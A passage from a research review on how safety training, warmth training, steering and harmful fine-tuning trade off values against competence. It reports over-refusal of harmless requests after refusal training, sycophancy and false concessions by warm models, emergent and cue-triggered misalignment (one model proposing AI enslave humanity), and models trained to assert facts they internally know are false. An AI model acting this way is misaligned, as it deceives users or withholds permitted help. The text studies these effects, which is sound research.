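The 58% is lower than the simplest account of curvature predicts. If the quadratic approximation held over the distances that fine-tuning covers, weighting the changes by curvature on the old task should predict forgetting almost perfectly. Either the weights moved too far for the approximation or the estimate of curvature was too crude. Divergence on the new task predicts losses on a different task surprisingly well, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for this.

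The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and tested its earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. Divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates, though real differences between the tasks could also contribute.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task, even though the researchers used no KL penalty. Imitating correct examples brought similar improvement but much more forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained a model controlling a robot arm to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Larger models did not avoid the forgetting caused by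 imitation. In the chemistry task, the trade-off between learning and forgetting was much the same for Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Some apparent forgetting could be superficial, for instance if a model has only picked up a new answer format. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the models internally related random Wikipedia paragraphs to one another before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while an equally accurate model trained by imitation scored 0.56.

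### Why practice forgets less than imitation

Suppose that in the three-answer example B and C are both correct and A is wrong. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. Since the model already gives B 29 times as often as C, it should end up answering B about 97% of the time and C about 3%, which is 1.20 nats from the original model. If the trainers instead have it imitate an expert who always answers C, it moves 4.61 nats, nearly four times as far, even though both methods produce a model that is always right.

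Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet one of those conditions, so the theorem helps explain the results but doesn't guarantee them.

The experiments support this explanation. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with reinforcement learning, so the fact that reinforcement learning also pushes a model away from wrong answers does not seem to be what protects its old abilities. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved much like ordinary imitation. In the digit task, a network that imitated labels calculated to require the least movement forgot even less than under reinforcement learning, which shows that imitation does not have to be destructive. A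 developer who wanted to teach new values by imitation could have the model write many responses and train it on those that already express the values.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes produces the wanted responses. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt. With that many samples, an answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 47% chance of appearing, but an answer with a probability of one in a million would appear for only about one prompt in 16,000. Reinforcement learning causes little forgetting partly because it stays close to what the model already does, and this may also prevent it from instilling some values. Briefly training the model to imitate the wanted responses could make them common enough to reward. These experiments tested only skills, so it remains an assumption that the same relationship holds for changes of values.

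### When old and new behaviour conflict

Trainers can also try to protect old behaviour directly. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* analyses two ways of doing this. One adds examples of the old behaviour to the training data and gives them a weight $\lambda$. The shortfall on the new task, compared with the best possible performance, is then at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x} q(x)\, D(x)$$

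The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. $q(x)$ is the share of the old-behaviour data that consists of prompt $x$, and $D(x)$ is the divergence between the two datasets' responses to $x$. If a fifth of the old-behaviour data consists of shared prompts, the two datasets' responses to them differ by 2 nats, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.2 nats. If the datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero however large $\lambda$ is.

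The theorem is about learning a new task while staying safe, but the mathematics doesn't depend on which dataset is about safety, so it applies equally to learning new values while staying competent. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents can't also answer it, but it can still solve an equation. If teaching a model to refuse also makes it worse at algebra, the cause is the training rather than a conflict between its values and abilities.

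But the theorem assumes that the model can represent both kinds of behaviour at once and training finds the best compromise. These assumptions rule out most of the interference through shared weights that causes catastrophic forgetting, so real training could still reduce competence even when the bound is zero.

In tests with a Llama-2 model, the new task with the smallest shortfall was code editing, which shared few prompts with the old data. That fits the theorem, though the old data were general instructions, such as requests for summaries, rather than safety examples.

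The other approach keeps the weights within a fixed distance of where they started. If the loss on the old behaviour can rise by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, a limit of $\epsilon$ keeps the additional loss to at most $L\epsilon$. In the tests, this protected old behaviour well but allowed less learning than mixing in old examples did. One would expect this if distance in weights is a poor predictor of forgetting, because the limit also prevents harmless changes.

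### Drifting into sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that even if only a few directions have high curvature, moving the weights only in the others stops preventing damage as training continues. They ask why training a model on a harmless task can weaken its safety, but their reasoning would apply to any ability that depends on a few sensitive directions.

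Suppose $g$ is the slope of the new task's error as the weights change. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

Springer and colleagues assume that training initially moves the weights nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. But the slope changes as the weights move, which can bend their path toward those directions. If it does, movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with $t^4$. If $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends toward the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, the damage is at least about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. Training for twice as long therefore does 16 times the damage, so a model could seem unharmed for a while and then deteriorate quickly without crossing any threshold.

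Springer and colleagues call this deterioration structurally inevitable, but that holds only under their conditions. The damage must be concentrated in a few directions, training must start out nearly perpendicular to them, and the path must bend toward them. They also assume that the original model's safe behaviour is already ideal, though a weaker assumption suffices. The law applies only early in training, and only if the error their theorem allows is negligible. That error grows with the cube of the distance moved, and over short times a cubic term can outweigh a quartic one.

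Their experiments with two small models did not test the $t^4$ law. They found that curvature was concentrated in a few directions, but they estimated it from only 100 safe responses, which limits how many directions could have shown any. They also scored each training run by how far it moved the weights in sensitive directions. When training could change every weight, the score mostly separated datasets that made the models much more harmful from those that did not. It failed for LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

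Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken a model's safety measurably. Springer and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either conversation summaries or school mathematics.

### Steering as a dose

Researchers can study the strength of steering in the same way as the size of a training change. They usually steer a model by choosing a direction $v$ in its activations and replacing each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. They often compute $v$ from contrasting texts, as Kim and colleagues did. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors.

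Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the effect of steering strength $\alpha$ mathematically in a simplified language model. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of word $z$ after text that shows the trait, minus the same average after text that does not. Their definitions imply that steering multiplies the probability of each possible next word by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Reward training with a KL penalty follows the same rule, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increases, most words related to the trait become more likely at first, then less likely as the few words with the largest $M(z)$ take up more of the probability. In the earlier example, the probability of answer B likewise rose from 0.29 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31.

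For small doses, the model's error in predicting ordinary text rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

where the last factor is the average variance of $M$ across possible next words. Doubling a small dose therefore quadruples the damage, but a sufficiently small dose does almost none. The theory assumes that the original model has learned its training data perfectly, which makes it unsurprising that any change is for the worse. The more useful result is that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve around zero in eleven real models. At very high doses the error levelled off, because the output no longer depended on the prompt at all.

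Other experiments suggest an effective range of doses below the point where the text breaks down. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that traits showed most strongly at low to moderate doses, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as the dose rose and approached zero at the highest. The traits presumably faded at higher doses because incoherent text can't express them well.

The choice of steering direction also matters. *Genesis Steering* (2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that models tend to refuse needlessly. The table compares two directions built from different sets of examples.

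| Dose | Direction 1: refusals | Direction 1: degenerate output | Direction 2: refusals | Direction 2: degenerate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 59% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 6 | 99% | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 92% | 21% |

Direction 1 changed the model's behaviour more than direction 2 did at every dose above 2, and it never made the text degenerate. More frequent refusal therefore can't explain the damage from direction 2. But coherent text is a low standard of competence, and a model that refuses every harmless request isn't very useful.

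MMLU is a more demanding test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model steered toward honesty or compassion. One method kept MMLU within about 3 points of its original level at every strength tested. Another intervened whenever an activation fell on the wrong side of a boundary. It lowered the score by 16 points when the target was honesty, but by much less when the target was compassion. The larger drop was probably due to the placement of the boundary rather than to honesty itself, since much neutral text fell on the wrong side and the method kept correcting it unnecessarily. A third method did the most damage, and the model's scores collapsed at high strengths.

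A change can also cause damage that tests of general ability do not detect. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separately measures general ability, closely related behaviour and resistance to attack, because a method that does well on one may fail on another. Steering models away from needless refusals largely preserved their general abilities and their refusal of harmful requests, but the paper finds that steering can appear effective while undermining safety.

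### Steering compared with trained changes

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared steering and training on the same scale. A trained change to the weights can be multiplied by a number, just as a steering vector can, so they scaled steering vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight updates up and down in the same way. They tested two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, on tendencies such as psychopathy and power-seeking.

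For each prompt, the researchers used a pair of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the model's probabilities of giving these answers, its preference is $\ln(P_+/P_-)$. They measured its usefulness by $P_+ + P_-$, reasoning that a competent model should give a proper review of one kind or the other. As the strength of the change grew, preference rose in a nearly straight line and then levelled off. Usefulness stayed near its maximum over a narrow range around zero, then gradually declined. The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of change.

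Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's activations normally stay in a limited region, and that later parts of the network handle them badly when a large push moves them outside it. Their equations fit the curves very closely, but the equation for preference has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Their measure of usefulness is also narrow, because it would rate a model as less useful if it switched to a third review that was as well written as the other two.

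The researchers then designed a training objective that rewards the wanted preference and penalises a loss of usefulness. On a test that combines the wanted trait with fluency and instruction-following, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 1.62 out of 2 with a weight update, 1.64 with LoRA and 1.65 with a steering vector. A simple steering vector computed from average activations scored only 1.06. For that model, the training objective mattered far more than whether the researchers changed weights or activations.

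### Slopes that look like thresholds

When changes are small, the damage from altering a model's weights or steering it grows with the square of the distance moved. Accepting a loss of 2 points instead of 1 therefore lets trainers move the model about 1.4 times as far in a given direction. The curve has no natural stopping place, so the limit depends on the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ and on how steep the curve is for the chosen method.

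A smooth change can still produce sudden jumps in test results. In the three-answer example, a test might record only the most likely answer. As trainers gradually lower β, that answer switches from A to B at about 1.13 and from B to C at about 0.59, although the probabilities change smoothly. The score on a single MMLU question can jump in the same way. The rise in degenerate text from 1% to 21% between two doses may also be less abrupt than it looks, because the experiment tried no doses in between.

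To find a real threshold in values, researchers would have to show that competence collapses at about the same change in values, whatever method they use to produce it. They would need to compare models that moved equally far from the original but toward different values, and models that reached the same values by moving different distances. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparisons of training methods come closest, but they concern chemistry and digits rather than values.

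## What training for safety and warmth costs in accuracy

Most of the evidence on how changing a model's values affects its competence comes from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the alignment tax, the loss of competence caused by such training, to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. In 2022 OpenAI reported an alignment tax in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings to follow instructions. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This did not change the human ratings, so its success suggests that much of the loss was ordinary forgetting.

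### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

Safety training can reduce accuracy far more in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. The reasoning training had made it much more accurate but also raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

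Huang and colleagues tried to make the model safe again with two datasets, each containing 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. They trained the model to imitate the refusals in five passes through the data. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, the same kind of short, fixed thought precedes every refusal. In SafeChain, which another group produced with a DeepSeek model, long chains of reasoning precede the answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and other mathematics problems (MATH500).

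| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points on average and only halved the harmful answers. SafeChain's 10-point loss on AIME24 amounts to just three of the test's 30 questions, but DirectRefusal's 43-point loss on MATH500 is much too large to be due to chance.

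DirectRefusal may have done so much damage because imitating a thousand short stock thoughts taught the model not only to refuse but also to think briefly about everything, including algebra. The SafeChain model could fail at both refusal and accuracy in the same response. When the researchers asked it for a Spanish swear word, it tried to answer but no longer found the right word.

Two other reasoning models also lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. One of them, a DeepSeek model, lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues conjectured that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which made the text familiar. But this model's behaviour also changed less: its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

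Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence, from two datasets and one training method, is too limited to support that conclusion.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested the conjecture about familiar text. They asked a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, to rewrite the reasoning and answers from a safety dataset in its own words. They kept the original wording if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original dataset and another on the rewritten one, with the same settings.

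Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. The researchers repeated the comparison with two more datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning in STAR-1's examples is based on written safety policies, while the reasoning in R1-ACT's always follows the same three steps. The last column is calculated from the researchers' figures.

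| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 58% |

Both versions of a dataset teach the model to refuse the same requests, so they teach nearly the same values. Most of the difference in accuracy must therefore come from how the responses are worded. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it learns from responses it was already likely to give.

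Some of the recovered accuracy may come from safety training changing the model's behaviour less. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks (requests that use tricks to get round a model's refusals), rewriting DirectRefusal lowered safe responses from 98.8% to 91.2%. In a model with 32 billion parameters, rewriting raised accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training, but lowered safe responses on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%. With R1-ACT, however, rewriting recovered 21 points of accuracy without changing the average safety score.

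Familiarity may not be what helped, because rewriting also breaks up repetition. The datasets that gained most were the two with a rigid template, while STAR-1, whose reasoning was already more varied, gained little. Having a different model rewrite DirectRefusal with as much variety and at the same length could separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered equally well, variety would matter more than familiarity.

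Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as models drifted from their original way of writing. With 600 safety examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples went from none to all, and the models' answers became more like the original model's. But the researchers measured this similarity on answers to mathematics problems, and a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers for that reason alone. A more informative test would measure how improbable each safety example was under the original model before training, and check whether that predicted the drop in accuracy.

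### Training a model to be warm

Warmth is harder to separate from accuracy than refusal is, because a warm reply to someone who is mistaken may avoid correcting them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer. They told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write like a close friend, while preserving all factual details (the instructions are in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). They checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals.

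They then asked the original and warm models factual questions and let them answer freely. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warm models made more errors on every task:

| Task | Increase in errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

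The average increase was 7.4 points, after controlling for differences between tasks and models. The paper's abstract lists increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference toward the model. Statements of anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference. When users added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion.

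To test whether any change of style would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. This is a better control than unrelated harmless data would be, because only the style of the responses differs. The match is imperfect, though, because the cold GPT-4o needed gentler training settings than the warm one to remain stable, and the two styles may differ in more than warmth. Warm responses were also shorter, but warmth training still raised error rates by 7.0 points after controlling for length.

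### A loss without much forgetting

Four of the five warm models kept roughly their original scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The fifth, the smallest Llama model, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models therefore seem to have kept most of their knowledge, but were less likely to give the right answer in conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this from research on how people talk. People who want to protect a relationship often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone, so warm language in human writing tends to come with these habits. A model may learn the habits along with the language. If so, better protection against forgetting would not fix the problem, because the model still has the relevant knowledge, but being warm conflicts with telling the truth.

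This explanation fits the results for sadness and false beliefs well, but it doesn't account for all the errors. Plain trivia questions involve no feelings to protect and no opinion to contradict, yet warm models still did worse on them. In the 2025 version of the study, for example, a warm Mistral model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up that had never happened and named John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. The model seems to have learned a habit of conceding and apologising, which it used even when nobody had objected.

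A model could be both warm and accurate even if warmth and truth compete. For example, "I'm sorry you're having a bad day, but the Earth is round" is both kind and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, though they leave open whether this would work.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) take a similar approach to a different side effect of warmth training, which they found made models easier to jailbreak. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, by contrast, refused harmful requests about as often as before. To test whether the weakness came from warmth itself or from how researchers build the data, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' side of the conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming responses. This gives the model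 examples of being warm without giving in. The same idea might reduce factual errors, but resistance to jailbreaks does not measure accuracy.

### Cases with little measured loss

Some larger changes of character appear to reduce accuracy very little. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease gently. A larger model answered a range of prompts according to these statements, and the researchers trained the smaller model to favor those answers over its own. The smaller model then generated 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too.

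Learning the personas changed more than the models' stock phrases. Maiya and colleagues had each model silently choose between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and act on its choice in a conversation, while another model judged which trait it had picked. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after the models learned the same personas.

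Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss on common benchmarks. Their method should limit forgetting because it combines a KL penalty, small LoRA updates and a second stage that uses the model's own text. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models would also have shown almost no loss on common benchmarks. Maiya and colleagues' sycophantic persona always agrees with the user, so it is wrong whenever the user is wrong, however well it does on multiple-choice questions. Their loving persona validates feelings, much as the warm models do. One would have to test these personas on questions from sad or mistaken users before concluding that they are as reliable as the original models.

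Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten faults, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, so about three quarters of their methods used text written by the target model itself. For all ten faults, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

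Chen and colleagues checked whether each method damaged competence, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on at least one test lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a method could lose 11 to 13 points and still pass. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that competence is unchanged.

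Across the ten reported methods, MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight cases and GSM8K scores in seven, although the method for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the ten cases share a starting model, so they are not fully independent, but these methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

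Instruction-following in particular can suffer because a model trained to ignore some instructions may start ignoring others. Deceptive models, for example, often change a correct answer when someone adds a sentence offering a tip for a different one. An obvious fix is to train them to ignore such additions, but one of the agents noted in its write-up that a model can overgeneralise this and ignore all added text, including a harmless request to answer in three bullet points. The agent therefore included examples in which the model should obey the added instruction. Training a model to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack the model, is difficult for the same reason, since the model must ignore some instructions while following others that may look much alike.

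### Losses from data, from method and from the value itself

Safety training sometimes lowers a model's accuracy without improving its values, so better values cannot explain the loss. When Huang and colleagues trained LIMO, a third reasoning model, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The wording of the training data can account for much of such a loss. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, rewriting the same refusals recovered between 20% and 77% of the lost accuracy.

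The choice of training method can matter as much. Xie and colleagues' model still scored 9 points below its original level after full fine-tuning on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. When they trained it on the same data with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, its average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%, and it responded safely to 98.7% of harmful requests. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without getting worse at science and mathematics. The result needs replication, because QLoRA training on the original DirectRefusal data had no effect on three of the four safety tests, which is odd given how well full fine-tuning on that data taught the model to refuse.

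A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model has learned to judge requests well. Training on ten examples from STAR-1 raised the rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest from zero to about 70%. The new disposition to refuse was too broad, and it kept the model from using abilities it still had. Better data could narrow it. Training on all of R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests, led to needless refusals in 19% of cases, compared with 56% after training on ten harmful requests alone.

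Warmth is the clearest case of a value itself reducing accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also made three models warmer using only instructions, which can't cause forgetting because they don't change the weights. Errors still tended to rise, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, error rates rose by up to 14 points in a Qwen model and 12 in a Llama model. Warmth need not always reduce accuracy this much, since the instructions were to reassure and validate users, with no mention of disagreeing honestly.

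The drops in IFEval scores are harder to classify because they could come from the training itself or from teaching the model to ignore certain instructions. A benign control would help separate these two possibilities. If the second is the cause, developers will need to teach models more precisely which instructions to ignore.

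## What survives when a model is trained toward harmful values

Training for safety or warmth mostly adjusts a model that already behaves well. Training a model toward harmful values can change it much further, so it is a harder test of whether general competence survives.

### Narrow training, broad harm

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, versus 0% for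 the original. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical reflections.

One explanation, from Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, is that further training can change which character a language model plays as its assistant. An assistant that slips security flaws into a user's program without warning resembles a malicious character more than a helpful one, so training on such examples would make the malicious character more likely to appear. That character would also behave badly outside programming. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Miles Wang and colleagues, who found an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with that feature strengthens or weakens the misaligned behaviour.

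The context of the code also matters. A referee noted in the *Peer Review File* for Betley and colleagues' paper that the effect does not appear when users in the training data ask for insecure code on purpose. This fits the persona account, because supplying flawed code on request, say for a lesson on security, isn't malicious. But the effect may only be hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from that training.

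These models help show how far values can change, because the change reaches topics the training never mentioned, yet many of the models still write sensibly. In Costa and Vicente's tests, GPT-4o's answers scored 99.5 out of 100 for coherence before training on insecure code and 95.8 afterwards. Other models did worse. Qwen3.5, an open model much larger than those in most earlier experiments, fell from 96.7 to 42.5.

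Some tests of competence are hard to apply to such models because the score depends partly on whether the model answers honestly. Dubiński and colleagues report that Betley's misaligned models answered 47.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, less than the original model. A model that has begun to mislead people could score lower on this test without having lost any knowledge.

### Malice compared with misinformation

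Researchers can separate new values from new errors by training one copy of a model on malicious answers and another on answers that are merely incorrect. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They collected 6,000 ordinary questions each about health, careers and car maintenance, and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant that wants to cause suffering. For comparison, they used an existing set of incorrect advice that expresses no particular character.

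The models trained on the evil character became clearly malicious, even on subjects outside their training, yet their MMLU scores in the sciences, social sciences and humanities were almost unchanged. Training on incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment but lowered scores across subject areas.

The near absence of misalignment after incorrect advice is surprising, because other groups have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice. Su and colleagues used a strict definition that required a clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of something illegal or plainly unethical, so milder changes would not have counted. The models also showed the evil character less strongly than two others they were taught, a sycophantic one and one that makes up facts, so they probably did not become as malicious as their training examples.

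The wording of the two datasets may explain part of the difference in MMLU scores. GPT-5 wrote the malicious answers, but the incorrect advice came from earlier research, so one set may have been more like the models' earlier training data and caused less forgetting. The MMLU comparison also has no benign control. Training a third copy on GPT-5's correct answers to the same questions would show whether malicious training lowered the score more than harmless training does.

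### Saying what the model does not believe

A model trained on false statements may come to represent them as true, and so lose knowledge, or it may learn to assert things it still represents as false, which is closer to a change of values. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measured which happened. The paper treated a model as believing a statement if its internal activations, or the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, favoured that statement over the alternative.

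Researchers prepared five sets of increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and an extremely wrong one was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was harmful in itself. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters was trained on the mathematical errors, and the share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned was 4% after training on the mildest errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. In free text, the model gave wrong answers to the kind of question it had been trained on, but it still assigned the highest probability to the true answer when it had to choose from a list.

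MMLU scores fell slightly after some of the trivia training, and IFEval scores fell slightly after some of the cooking training, but these losses in competence did not grow as the answers became more wrong. If harmful values themselves reduced competence, the most misaligned models should have had the largest losses.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the model already believed. One was that Britain voted to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. They generated two sets of training answers claiming that Remain had won. For one set, they instructed the model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which Britain had stayed. They deleted these prompts before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

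Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood, but the answers written under instruction caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. Within that set, misalignment was greatest for the facts that the model still internally represented as true, with a correlation of 0.96. In these experiments, a model's values changed most when it retained the correct fact, which may also explain Su and colleagues' results. Their models may have learned the incorrect advice as fact, which would lower MMLU scores without making the models malicious, but the study did not measure belief.

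The researchers tested general competence in more detail for two of the facts, the referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. IFEval scores were five to eight points lower than those of a control model trained the same way on the true version of events, and the control had also lost some ability to follow instructions.

If the models follow about 80% of IFEval's 541 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so gaps of this size on both facts are unlikely to be sampling noise. But each model comes from a single training run, and repeated runs on the same data can also differ. The loss resembles the fall in IFEval scores in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments. Instruction-following may be easier to disturb than knowledge, whether training makes a model better or worse behaved.

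The steady MMLU scores are good evidence that the knowledge is still in the network, but they don't guarantee that a user can get it out. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the test by the probability of each answer letter, and their models' multiple-choice probabilities favoured the truth even when their free answers did not, so a model with an excellent score in history might still tell people that Britain never left the European Union.

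### Characters with less nuance

If emergent misalignment is only a change of character, the model should still play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training can also damage this ability. They use "persona model" for the mechanism with which a model represents characters and keeps them distinct, and "persona-model collapse" for the deterioration of that mechanism. A model could undergo both changes at once, becoming more malicious and worse at playing any character.

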